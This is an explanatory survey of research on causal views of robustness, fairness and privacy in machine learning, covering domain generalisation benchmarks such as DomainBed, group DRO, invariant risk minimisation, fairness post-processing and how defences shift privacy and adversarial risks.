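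Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what we can infer from observing something. In this collection, a blue background makes a turtle 95% likely. Intervention concerns what happens when someone sets a variable to a value, written do(·), which removes the arrows into that variable. If an editor pastes blue water behind every animal, half of the pictures still show turtles:

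$$P(\text{turtle}\mid \text{blue})=0.95,\qquad P\big(\text{turtle}\mid do(\text{blue})\big)=0.5$$

A counterfactual concerns a particular case, such as what the answer would have been if this turtle had been on sand, in the same light and seen from the same angle. The correct label would have been the same, but a classifier that uses only colour would have given a different one.

### The training schemes as interventions

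ERM learns from associations. Liu and colleagues place data augmentation, worst-case augmentation and domain-adversarial training one level higher, at intervention. They compare augmentation to a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets a treatment. Here chance decides which background each animal gets:

$$P'(x\mid c)=\sum_b P(b)\,P(x\mid c,b)=P\big(x\mid do(c)\big)$$

In this formula, c is the animal, b the background, x the image and P′ the distribution of the randomised pictures. Half of the turtles now have water behind them, so colour no longer predicts the label. Augmentation also makes the outputs for different backgrounds similar. If the loss is a distance, and the outputs for the water and sand versions of a picture are each within 0.1 of the right answer, the two outputs are at most 0.2 apart.

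Worst-case augmentation replaces the average over backgrounds with the maximum, so the developer doesn't need to know how common each background is. Reweighting can imitate the trial without any new images if the data include exceptions. The weights from the earlier example, about 0.53 for the majority and 10 for the minority, make turtles by the water and turtles inland count equally.

Domain-adversarial training fits the causal account less well. It penalises a statistical association between the representation and a picture's background, without changing the background itself. Liu and colleagues describe this as an intervention on the representation, but whether it has the same effect as an intervention depends on the causal graph.

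The methods in the survey do not all assume the same graph, either. In the survey's main graph, an arrow runs from the animal's features to the image. Methods that use backdoor adjustment, which averages predictions over backgrounds, weighted by how common each one is, need the arrow to run from the image to the features. They treat the features as information that someone decodes from the image.

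### Which way the arrow points

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, started from a common test of language models, which is to change an irrelevant word and see whether the prediction changes. They call a model f counterfactually invariant to an attribute z if

$$f\big(X(z)\big)=f\big(X(z')\big)\qquad\text{for all } z,z'$$

where X(z) is the input that would have arisen if the attribute had been z. Nobody observes both versions of a real review, so they worked out which conditions an invariant model must satisfy in ordinary data.

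If the label causes the features, as when a critic's opinion of a film shapes the text of the review, the output must be independent of z among examples with the same label. In other cases the features cause the label, as when readers decide whether a review is helpful. The output must then be independent of z overall if an unobserved common cause links z to the label, but the first condition can apply if the correlation comes from how the examples were selected. When z is a sensitive attribute, the first condition is equalised odds and the second is demographic parity.

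The turtle pictures belong to the first case, because the animal shapes the image. A perfect shell detector satisfies the condition for that case, but it labels 95% of the pictures taken by the water and 5% of those taken inland as turtles. A developer who demanded independence overall would therefore reject it. Any detector that met that demand would have error rates on the two kinds of picture that add up to at least 0.9, by Zhao and Gordon's minimum.

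The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose half of all reviews are of books, and that book reviews are always cheerful and other reviews always gloomy. Half of the reviews of each kind are clear. Readers mark every book review as helpful, but mark other reviews as helpful only if they are clear. A model that uses only clarity ignores tone, as it should. But among the reviews that readers marked as helpful, it labels all of the gloomy ones helpful and only half of the cheerful ones. A penalty for dependence between the model's predictions and tone among reviews with the same label would therefore push the model away from using clarity.

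Veitch and colleagues tested the prediction by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, with each kind of penalty. In one experiment, they marked the words "the" and "a" in product reviews to encode an artificial attribute. The label was the score that the text was written to explain. Changing the marks flipped 1.4% of predictions with the matching penalty, and 2.8% at best with the wrong one. On unmarked reviews where the label shaped the text, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives. On a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, only the matching penalty improved worst-group accuracy.

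So a developer can use causal knowledge to choose between the marginal and conditional versions of domain-adversarial training. The three schemes alone give no basis for this choice. The developer needs to know only the direction of a few arrows in the causal graph, not the complete graph.

Satisfying the right independence condition doesn't guarantee invariance. Suppose a model labels a review "helpful" when it is either clear or cheerful, but not both, and that half of the cheerful reviews and half of the gloomy ones are clear. The model then labels half of each group "helpful", so its output is independent of tone. Yet changing only the tone flips every prediction. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) gives a general result that conditional independence puts no limit on how far a model departs from counterfactual invariance.

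Veitch and colleagues also warn against treating z as a domain label. The same independence condition holds when the groups are websites, given one more assumption, but they call this "essentially a coincidence". Nobody would expect a review's quality to stay the same if its author had written it for another website. Domain generalisation and fairness can therefore share a penalty even when the counterfactual behind it makes sense in only one of them.

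### Conflicting demands

Binkyte and colleagues (2026) use causality to explain why improving one kind of trustworthiness can harm another. Their goals include stability under changes of environment, sensitive attribute and irrelevant detail, as well as privacy, which requires a model to behave almost the same whether or not one person's record was in the training data. A model can raise its accuracy on the training distribution by using every correlation, including those that the other goals rule out. In *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals* (2025), Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues had recommended causal methods for reconciling these goals. The 2026 paper adds an explanation of where the conflicts come from and proposes "selective invariance", which means blocking some causal paths while leaving others open.

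Their illustration is a simulation of hospital readmission. A patient's age group A affects a laboratory measurement X₁ and the type of insurance Z. The hospital E has its own policy, and also leaves an artefact X₂ in the records that has no effect on readmission. A patient returns within 30 days if this score is high enough:

$$1.5\,X_1+1.5\,Z+0.2\,A+\text{policy}(E)+\text{constant}+\text{noise}$$

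Moving from one age group to the other raises X₁ by 0.8 on average, which adds 1.2 to the score. It also adds 0.2 directly, and another 1.5 if the patient's insurance changes from 0 to 1. Binkyte and colleagues count the path through the laboratory measurement as legitimate. They treat the path through insurance and the direct effect of age as unfair. The effect of hospital policy is legitimate too, but a model should ignore the artefact. They compared five methods on 6,000 simulated patients, with five random seeds:

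| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Uses age, laboratory measurement, artefact and insurance | Competitive accuracy, but worst on fairness, robustness and privacy |
| Privacy noise | Adds random noise to all four inputs | Substantial loss of accuracy, and an attacker can still infer insurance |
| Fairness penalty | Drops age and penalises different average predictions for the two age groups | Strong fairness, but lower accuracy, no gain in robustness and a collapse in explainability |
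| Partial causal knowledge | Drops age, redraws each patient's insurance from the other age group, and applies group DRO to six hospital environments | Best on robustness |
| Full causal graph | Uses only the laboratory measurement and the hospital | Best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability |

The conflict is clearest with the fairness penalty. It can't distinguish the unfair path through insurance from the legitimate path through the laboratory measurement, so it weakens both, and the model's predictions then depend more on the artefact.

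The full graph's success is less impressive than the table suggests, because three of its four wins followed from the design. The fairness score measures how far a prediction moves when only the insurance changes, and this model never receives the insurance. The explainability score is the share of variation in the predictions that comes from the laboratory measurement and the hospital, which are the model's only inputs. The privacy score depends on how well an attacker can infer insurance from the prediction and the laboratory measurement. Since the hospital is unrelated to insurance, the prediction adds no information about insurance beyond what the measurement already provides.

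The model's fourth win is on accuracy, even though dropping age and insurance loses real information, since both affect readmission in the simulation. It probably still came first because it alone had the hospital itself as an input, while the others had only the noisy artefact. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and reply that the graph justifies including the hospital.

The full graph did worse on the robustness test, which used a third hospital that was missing from the training data. From the first hospital to the second, the average artefact rises from 0 to 1.5 and the policy effect rises from 0.2 to 0.8. A model that extends this trend linearly to the third hospital, where the artefact averages 3, predicts a policy effect of 1.4, but the true value is −0.3. The graph correctly implies that a model should ignore the artefact, but it contains no information about the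 policy of an unseen hospital.

Binkyte and colleagues caution that all the results come from one synthetic model with one set of coefficients. They did not vary the graph or the size of the effects, so they don't claim the pattern is general.

### What a robust agent must have learned

A theorem gives the causal view stronger support. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that chooses well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The changes include fixing a variable at some value, shifting it, and random mixtures of these. The agent may know which change has occurred, but it cannot practise in the new conditions. If its decisions are always optimal, an observer can almost always reconstruct from them the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects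 its goal. If its decisions are slightly suboptimal, the reconstruction errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

The proof works by finding mixtures at which the best decision changes. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether a patient will recover, without examining the patient. A hospital gives the patient a treatment with probability q, and otherwise something happens that rules out recovery. If 80% of treated patients recover, the chance of recovery is 0.8q, so the best guess switches from "no" to "yes" at q = 0.625. An observer who sees the switch can calculate the recovery rate as 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. If the hospital instead withholds the treatment with probability q and the switch comes at q = 0.833, 60% recover without it. The observer can therefore infer from the agent's guesses that the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points.

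Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without experimenting, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Labelled data from one domain may show exactly how often two variables occur together, but both directions of causation usually fit those figures equally well. Guaranteeing good predictions after every change requires identifying the direction of causation, so no method can do it from such data alone. All three training schemes therefore need further assumptions, or data that reflect the changes.

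The result requires robustness to changes in every relevant variable, which is far more than most developers ask for. It originally applied only to agents whose decisions do not affect their environment, but *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removed that restriction. Other kinds of flexibility require less causal knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) showed that an agent that can pursue many multi-step goals in a single environment must have learned to predict that environment. Unlike an agent that adapts to new environments, it does not need to know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

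### Unknown graphs and mild changes

Developers rarely have the causal graph, and a wrong graph can lead to the wrong invariances. Binkyte and colleagues reply that a partial graph may be enough, or that a model can learn stable relationships from varied environments without a graph.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is the best-known attempt to do the latter, and it needs many training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies data in which some features have the same relationship with the label in every environment and others have a relationship that varies. In the linear case, IRM finds the right model if there are more training environments than dimensions of varying features. Otherwise it relies on the varying features.

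For example, suppose that two varying features point towards the right label with strengths 1 and 3 in one environment, and 3 and 1 in another. Each feature is unstable, but their sum has a strength of 4 in both environments, so it looks invariant. If both strengths are −2 in a new environment, the sum has a strength of −4 and points towards the wrong label. Adding this third environment to the training data would expose the problem, because no combination of the two features has the same strength in all three unless both get zero weight. IRM succeeded on coloured digits with two environments and only one varying feature, but photographs could have thousands of varying features.

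More complicated models can fail even with more environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a model that almost satisfies the IRM objective and is nearly identical to the right model on the training data, but behaves like ERM in environments that differ enough from the training environments. If the correlations reverse in these new environments, its accuracy is close to zero. Binkyte and colleagues take these results as a reason to collect data from more diverse environments.

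Real changes between domains may also be too mild for causal features to help. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, examined 16 prediction tasks with real tabular data, including hospital readmission. For each task, they used existing research to identify a set of features that clearly cause the outcome and a larger set that arguably do. Models that used every available feature were more accurate than models limited to either set, both in the original domain and in the new one, and their accuracy fell no further between domains. Even adding effects of the outcome helped. For diabetes, these include high blood pressure and heart disease. IRM and similar methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features.

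Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theorems. Causal features are the safest choice against arbitrarily large changes, but a symptom that predicts a disease with 90% accuracy in one hospital and 80% in another is still more useful than a cause that predicts it with 70% accuracy in both. They argue that advocates of causal methods now have to find real datasets on which those methods work better. Their study measured accuracy, so it is not evidence against using causal graphs to decide which influences are unfair.

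### Pixel noise and explanations

Adversarial examples are hard to fit into the causal view because no obvious variable corresponds to a pattern of tiny pixel changes. Liu and colleagues introduce a variable for the attack, which records whether someone altered the image and how, and treat it as a confounder. But ordinary training images contain no attacks, so this variable has the same value for every image and cannot explain any correlation in the data. Richens and Everitt instead count adversarial noise as an intervention on the input. That is reasonable, but any change to an image is an intervention on it, so this doesn't settle which changes preserve the correct label. The usual criterion, a limit on the size of the change, comes from geometry rather than from a causal graph.

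Explanation also fits the causal account awkwardly. Binkyte and colleagues define it as selective invariance, meaning that a model should ignore irrelevant changes and respond predictably and meaningfully to relevant ones. A huge network could meet this definition by responding only to the shell and still be impossible for anyone to understand. A rule that predicts readmission from insurance type alone is easy to understand but would score zero for explainability in the simulation. The fairness-constrained model also scored badly, although it was a logistic regression with only three inputs. The score measures whether a model uses approved features. Binkyte and colleagues concede that their measure is narrow and that a sound evaluation would need human subjects. Causal abstraction, which tests whether a simpler causal model describes a network's computation, connects causality and explanation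 more closely.

### Do the conflicts count against a common core?

A framework can express both compatible and incompatible demands without being wrong, just as mechanics describes both forces that add up and forces that cancel. But very many requirements fit the definition of invariance that Binkyte and colleagues use, because it specifies neither the set of changes nor the behaviour that has to remain stable. The better argument for causality comes from Veitch and colleagues, who used a causal graph to predict which penalty would work and then confirmed the prediction. Their work gives fairness and robustness to changed data a shared theorem, provided the developer knows the direction of the arrows in the graph.

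The conflicts are stronger evidence against a shared cause. In the simulation, insurance affects readmission by the same amount in every hospital. Someone who wants a model that works in new hospitals should therefore use insurance as a dependable causal feature, while someone who wants a fair model should leave it out because it is a proxy for age. Liu and colleagues' hypothesis that models fail because they do not learn "the desired features" therefore refers to different features in the two fields. They allow for this by putting "causal" in quotation marks, since the features that fairness favours need not be causal in the usual sense. Binkyte and colleagues likewise accept that people may object to a decision based on a real causal relationship, and that the choice is then an ethical or legal one.

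## Do methods borrowed from another field work as predicted?

If methods from different fields share a mathematical core and differ only in what is plugged into it, a method that works in one field should work in another after the substitution. Researchers have tried many such substitutions, and some succeeded, but many did no better than carefully tuned empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

A failure has three possible explanations. The template may be wrong because the new problem needs something the formula leaves out. The part plugged into the template may be wrong, as when a developer hides the wrong attribute or divides the data into the wrong groups. Or the benchmark's data, baseline or tuning rules may hide a real difference. Only a wrong template counts directly against Liu and colleagues' claim.

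### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight specialised methods on DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets. The datasets include the coloured digits, PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), and pictures from wildlife cameras in different places. Each run held out one domain for testing and trained on the others. Several of the methods were borrowed. DANN came from domain adaptation, as did CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the representations. Group DRO came from work on known groups, and here each domain served as a group.

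A researcher must choose settings for every method, such as the weight λ. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations. The first uses held-back data from the training domains, and the second leaves out each training domain in turn. The third uses data from the test domain, which a real developer would not have, so they do not consider it a valid way to compare methods.

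| Average accuracy (%) | Chosen on training domains | Chosen by leaving out a domain | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| Conditional DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD (matches distributions directly) | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

No method beat ERM by more than one point under any rule. ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning explain this. Earlier papers may therefore have reported gains over weak baselines. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that some competing methods might beat ERM with the same improvements.

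Except on the digit images, every method, including the ERM baseline, trained on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images. Random augmentation is milder than worst-case augmentation, but it can remove some of the same spurious features. The comparison therefore shows that the other methods add little to ordinary augmentation, but it doesn't show that altering the data is useless.

The choice of tuning rule can hide a difference between methods, as it did on the coloured digits. The test environment reverses the relationship between colour and label, but a model that relies on colour scores best on data from the training environments, so tuning on that data selects it. Tuned this way, all nine methods averaged between 51.5% and 52.0%. When the researchers tuned on the test domain instead, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. IRM had this advantage only on this artificial dataset. On the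 other six, also tuned on the test domain, it averaged about 1.8 points less than ERM.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ask why anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons, when a developer could label a few cartoons. Nobody knows the highest possible accuracy on these datasets. If ERM is already close to it, the benchmark cannot distinguish a good method from a useless one.

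### Aligning the wrong domains

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that DANN transfers from domain adaptation to domain generalisation. The original error bound includes the distance between the source and the target, which DANN reduces using unlabelled target examples. Domain generalisation provides no target examples, so DANN aligns the training domains with one another instead. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang, 2021) points out that the distances between training domains do not appear in the original bound, so "the motivating argument is lost".

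They build on a different bound, which does justify some alignment:

$$\mathrm{err}_{T}\ \le\ \eta+\sum_i \varphi_i\,\mathrm{err}_{i}+\tfrac12\min_{S\in\mathcal O} d(S,T)+\tfrac12\max_{i,j} d(P_i,P_j)$$

Here T is the new domain, the P's are the training domains, and d measures how well a classifier can tell two distributions apart. The φ's are fixed weights that sum to 1, and η is small if some model does well on both the new domain and the training domains. The set 𝒪 can contain every mixture of the training domains.

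DANN reduces the last term. Suppose the training domains are photographs, paintings and cartoons, η is 0.05, their average error is 0.05, and the largest distance between any two of them is 0.4. If the sketches are at distance 0.6 from the nearest mixture, the bound is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6. Aligning the training domains perfectly removes the 0.2. The 0.3 may remain or even grow, because a new representation can move the sketches further away. Sicilia and colleagues used this analysis to extend DANN and report that the extension improved its performance.

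The formula for domain-adversarial training fits domain generalisation exactly, but the theorem that originally justified it does not apply there.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers another explanation. Adding a penalty to the loss can make a model fit even the training domains worse, and this can outweigh any gain from the penalty on a new domain. The paper therefore minimises the penalty only among models that already minimise the ordinary loss, and interprets its results as support for this explanation. If it is right, the problem is how researchers combine the penalty with the loss rather than which penalty they choose.

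### W2D and OoD-Bench

Proponents of the three schemes have some positive results. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and Their Integrated Effect*, combined worst-case augmentation with sample reweighting in a method called W2D:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{m,\,w}\ w_i\,\ell\big(g(m\odot f_k(x_i;\theta)),\,y_i\big)\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_i w_i=1$$

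The mask m sets some parts of the representation to zero, g is the rest of the network, and w gives each example a weight. As written, the maximum would put all the weight on the hardest example. In practice, W2D selects the 10% to 50% of each batch with the highest losses, then removes the features the network relied on most, as in RSC. Near the end of training, it returns to whole batches so that no example is left out completely.

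They tested it under the rules of OoD-Bench, a successor to DomainBed that separates two kinds of change. In a diversity shift, the new domain has a style that the training data lack, such as sketches when the training data are photographs. In a correlation shift, the relationship between a spurious feature and the label changes. OoD-Bench uses a smaller network than DomainBed. A method's score is the number of datasets on which it is clearly better than ERM, minus the number on which it is clearly worse.

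Of the 16 specialised methods, four scored above zero on diversity shift and three on correlation shift, but only W2D did so on both. RSC did well on diversity shift but poorly on correlation shift, and group DRO did the reverse. DANN scored below zero on both. So methods often failed to transfer between two kinds of shift, even within what Liu and colleagues treat as one field.

Huang and colleagues also tested the two parts of W2D separately, choosing models on the training domains:

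| Accuracy (%) | ERM | Removing features only | Selecting hard examples only | W2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.5 | 82.8 | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 63.3 | 62.9 | 63.3 | 63.5 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 42.6 | 43.6 | 42.9 | 44.5 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 86.3 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 86.5 |

On PACS, the combined gain of 1.9 points is close to the sum of the separate gains, and on the wildlife pictures it is larger than the sum. This supports Wang's view that the schemes address different weaknesses and can be combined. On the other two datasets, the gain is only 0.2 points.

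The evidence on correlation shift is weak. W2D's positive score there comes entirely from the coloured digits, where it reached 31.0% and ERM 29.9%, both below chance, with a standard error of 0.9. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that W2D has no statistically significant advantage on the two more realistic datasets. A modified version, which first trains a biased classifier and then concentrates on the examples that are hard for that classifier, reached 70.8% on the digits, averaged over three test environments, compared with 51.5% for ERM. Huang and colleagues explain that those examples resemble the test data because this test reverses the correlation, but few developers could count on such a reversal.

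They also criticise DomainBed's settings. For RSC, these included removing half of the features on top of dropout, a standard technique that could disable another half, and RSC then learned hardly anything. Batches could also be as small as eight examples, which left few to select from for methods that favour hard examples. These are good reasons to think that DomainBed underrated some methods. But a group can also make its own method look better by choosing the range of settings for it.

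The 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues, which gave the error bound, combined worst-case augmentation with domain-adversarial training. *1000 Ideas for Your Next Trustworthy Machine Learning Paper* reports that even this minimal combination improved performance. If the improvement was over empirical risk minimisation (ERM), it does not show that the combination beats either method alone.

Wang adds that researchers who tried W2D on drug-related data often beat the best earlier results immediately, though he gives no figures. He also reports that W2D struggled with segmenting cell images, where a model labels every pixel. He suggests that segmentation losses fit the framework less naturally. For instance, an image might have a high loss because it contains many cell borders, so choosing "hard" images would mostly mean choosing crowded ones. Wang advises checking that a method's assumptions match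 the structure of the problem. This is sensible, but it greatly weakens the promise of transfer, because researchers can't tell from the template alone which problems match.

### Group DRO and simple balancing

Group DRO has transferred well between image and text problems with known groups. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) compared it with ERM on several datasets. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.9% on Waterbirds, where the groups depend partly on the image background. The increase was from 47.7% to 88.9% on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and only 6% of the blond celebrities are men, and from 58.6% to 69.8% on online comments grouped by mentions of demographic identities.

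These results depend on how the developer defines the groups. In the Waterbirds training data, 1,057 of the 1,241 pictures with water backgrounds show waterbirds, compared with 56 of the 3,554 with land backgrounds. A model that uses only the background is right about 85% of the water pictures and 98% of the land pictures. If the groups were just the two backgrounds, the model's error would be fairly low in both, so group DRO would do little to correct it. With four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, the model is wrong about every picture in the group of waterbirds on land. DomainBed used domains as groups, which may be one reason group DRO did not help there. Another possible reason is that DomainBed measured average accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy.

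But group DRO may be more complicated than necessary. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared leading methods with simply balancing the classes or groups, either by discarding examples from the larger ones or by giving those examples less weight. Balancing matched the best methods, trained faster and added no settings to tune. On Waterbirds, cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 pictures.

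Balancing is a form of sample reweighting in which the size of each example's group fixes its weight in advance. The result therefore supports the scheme but not its more elaborate versions, and makes "sophisticated weight estimation", one of Wang's suggestions for new papers, look less promising. Discarding examples also avoids a theoretical problem with reweighting, because a large network no longer has to fit them. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing can reduce worst-group error when the data are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are relatively common.

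Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels matter more for choosing the final model than for training. Many methods that train without group labels still use them for this choice. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that a simpler rule, choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, is surprisingly effective and needs no group labels.

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of its kind, training over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and health records. Existing algorithms improved results for small groups under some types of shift but not others. They also found that raising worst-group accuracy can worsen other important measures. For example, Zhang and colleagues' method raised worst-group accuracy on the online comments by about 10 points relative to ERM but lowered average accuracy from 92.1% to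 81.7%.

Differences between studies complicate such rankings. Group DRO scored 84.6% on Waterbirds in Creager and colleagues' experiments and 89.9% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. That 5.3-point gap is larger than the 3.6 points by which Zhang and colleagues' method beat the next-best method without group labels, on average.

### Domain-adversarial training on Waterbirds

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether DANN could remove a spurious feature. They assumed the backgrounds were unlabelled, so they inferred d from an ordinary ERM model. In one version, d was the class the ERM model predicted, which usually indicates the background because the model relies on it. In the other, d was whether the ERM model's prediction was correct, which serves as a guess at whether a picture belongs to a majority or a minority group.

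| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6 | 47.7 |
| DANN, d = inferred spurious attribute | 37.4 | 28.1 |
| DANN, d = inferred majority or minority | 67.3 | 47.2 |
| Correct-N-Contrast with a direct distance penalty | 88.9 | 85.9 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Group DRO, with true group labels | 89.9 | 88.9 |

Hiding the spurious attribute led to much worse performance on the worst group than ERM did. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because DANN aligns the domains without regard to class. Waterbirds appear in 85% of the training pictures with water and 2% of those with land, so by Zhao and Gordon's lower bound, if the representation revealed nothing about the background, the error rates on the two kinds of picture would add up to at least 0.84. Inferred labels add another problem, because when d is an ordinary network's guess at the type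 of bird, hiding d comes close to hiding the class the model has to predict.

The version that hides majority status avoids this conflict, because about 5% of each type of bird is in a minority group. But it also does less to stop the network from using the background, which may be why it gained so little.

*Correct-N-Contrast* uses the same kind of inferred labels to pull together the representations of examples that have the same class but different ERM predictions, and to push apart those with different classes but the same prediction. A simpler version that only reduces the distance between representations within each class worked about as well on Waterbirds. Zhang and colleagues proved that this distance, plus a term that shrinks as the groups grow, limits the gap between the worst group's loss and the average loss within a class.

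So alignment can work on Waterbirds if it compares examples of the same class. This makes it more likely that DANN failed because the wrong part was plugged in, but the successful versions also replaced the second model with direct comparisons, so the experiment does not isolate the role of class. In DomainBed, however, conditional DANN, which aligns within classes, did only about as well as DANN. This is unsurprising because class proportions usually differ much less between domains in such datasets than between backgrounds in Waterbirds.

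Hiding the attribute also may not be necessary, because a network can apparently keep information about the background without relying on it. On Waterbirds, the representation trained with the direct distance penalty contained far more information about the background than the one trained with full *Correct-N-Contrast* (an estimated 0.33 versus 0.002), yet their worst-group accuracies were almost the same.

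### Comparisons of fairness methods

Large comparisons of fairness methods have found a similar pattern. In *MEDFAIR* (2022), Yongshuo Zong, Yongxin Yang and Timothy Hospedales tested eleven algorithms on medical images. Methods designed to reduce bias did not significantly improve fairness over ERM, either on familiar data or on data from a new source. The rule for choosing the final model could make a significant difference, as it did in DomainBed.

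André Cruz and Moritz Hardt compared fairness methods for tabular data in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). The simplest method they compared was post-processing, which leaves a trained model unchanged and sets a separate threshold for each group. Suppose a model accepts 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in one group, but 70% and 10% in another. Lowering the second group's threshold might raise its rates to 80% and 20%, which would satisfy equalised odds. If no single threshold achieves this, choosing at random between thresholds can achieve it, though decisions may become less accurate for one group.

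Cruz and Hardt evaluated thousands of models and found that, at every level of fairness, post-processing an accurate model did at least as well as any other method they could evaluate. They attribute earlier, conflicting results to two mistakes. Some studies compared methods built on different underlying models, so a fairness method could do better just because it used a better classifier. Others compared methods that satisfied the fairness criterion to different degrees. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt reversed post-processing by adjusting the thresholds of models trained to be fair until the fairness constraint no longer applied, and then compared all the models on equal terms.

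Post-processing doesn't fit any of the three schemes, because it doesn't change the loss, the inputs or the weights used in training. For equalised odds on tabular data, borrowing a training method from another field may therefore be unnecessary. But a developer who uses separate thresholds must know each person's group when making the decision, which the law may forbid. A model trained to hide the group can be used without that information.

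Post-processing does not transfer easily to domain generalisation, either. A developer needs past outcomes for a group to set that group's threshold, and has none for a hospital that the model has never seen.

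## Does a defence against one failure protect against the others?

A defence against one failure often makes another worse. If Liu and colleagues are right that the failures share a cause, a method that makes a network stop using spurious features should help with all of them. Adversarial training pushes networks towards more stable features, but it can also make a model's training data easier to identify and leave some classes much less robust than others. Memorisation of the training data explains more of these side effects than spurious features do, but one defence can increase memorisation while another reduces it.

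### Overfitting and memorisation

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed how defences affect risks they were not designed for, and conjectured that overfitting and memorisation underlie these effects. A model overfits if it is more accurate on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record i:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=P\big[f(x_i)=y_i\mid \text{trained with } i\big]-P\big[f(x_i)=y_i\mid \text{trained without } i\big]$$

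The probabilities are over repeated training runs. If 95 of 100 models label a photograph of a rare turtle correctly when trained on it, and 30 of 100 do when trained without it, the score is 0.65. For a common turtle, the figures might be 99 and 98, which gives a score of 0.01.

Duddu and colleagues list eight factors that affect overfitting, memorisation or both. Four are training set size, model capacity, the number of input features and the number of classes with few examples. The other four are how much the model relies on stable features, how smooth its loss is, how far the training examples lie from the decision boundary, and how much the model's outputs differ between datasets, groups or models.

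The survey also covers privacy attacks, in which an attacker works out whether a record was in the training data (membership inference), guesses a sensitive attribute (attribute inference) or recovers training records (data reconstruction). The table gives the survey's findings for five defences. Outlier removal discards unusual training examples to remove harmful ones an attacker may have planted, and private training limits how much any one record can influence the model.

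| Defence | Adversarial inputs | Membership inference | Attribute inference | Data reconstruction | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Lower risk (its aim) | Higher | Unexplored | Higher | Higher |
| Outlier removal | Lower | Higher | Higher | Unexplored | Higher |
| Private training | Usually higher | Lower (its aim) | Lower | Lower (its aim) | Higher |
| Group fairness training | Higher | Higher | Lower, with an exception | Unexplored | Lower (its aim) |
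| Releasing explanations | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Mixed |

Fourteen of the side effects in the table are harmful and only three are helpful. Researchers may search more for harms than for unexpected benefits, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that fixing one failure helps fix the others.

### Predicting side effects

To predict a new side effect, Duddu and colleagues look for factors that a defence changes and that a risk depends on. They tested two such predictions, which they chose because they already had the code.

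The first prediction was that fairness training should make data reconstruction harder. Attackers benefit when a model's outputs differ between groups, and fairness training reduces those differences. On census records with 10 features, the researchers used domain-adversarial training to hide race and sex in the model's output. The attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted. However, the model's accuracy also fell from 84.4% to 78.0%, so the error may have risen because the outputs contained less information of every kind. With 20 or 30 features, the fair and ordinary models had almost the same reconstruction error.

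The second prediction was that explanations should reveal the make-up of the training data. An attacker saw only feature attributions and had to determine whether women made up 50% or 10% of the training records. With 15 features, the attacker was right 81% of the time using integrated gradients and 65% using SmoothGrad, compared with 50% for guessing. With 35 features, these figures fell to 50% and 57%. Larger models leaked more, although all the models were about equally accurate.

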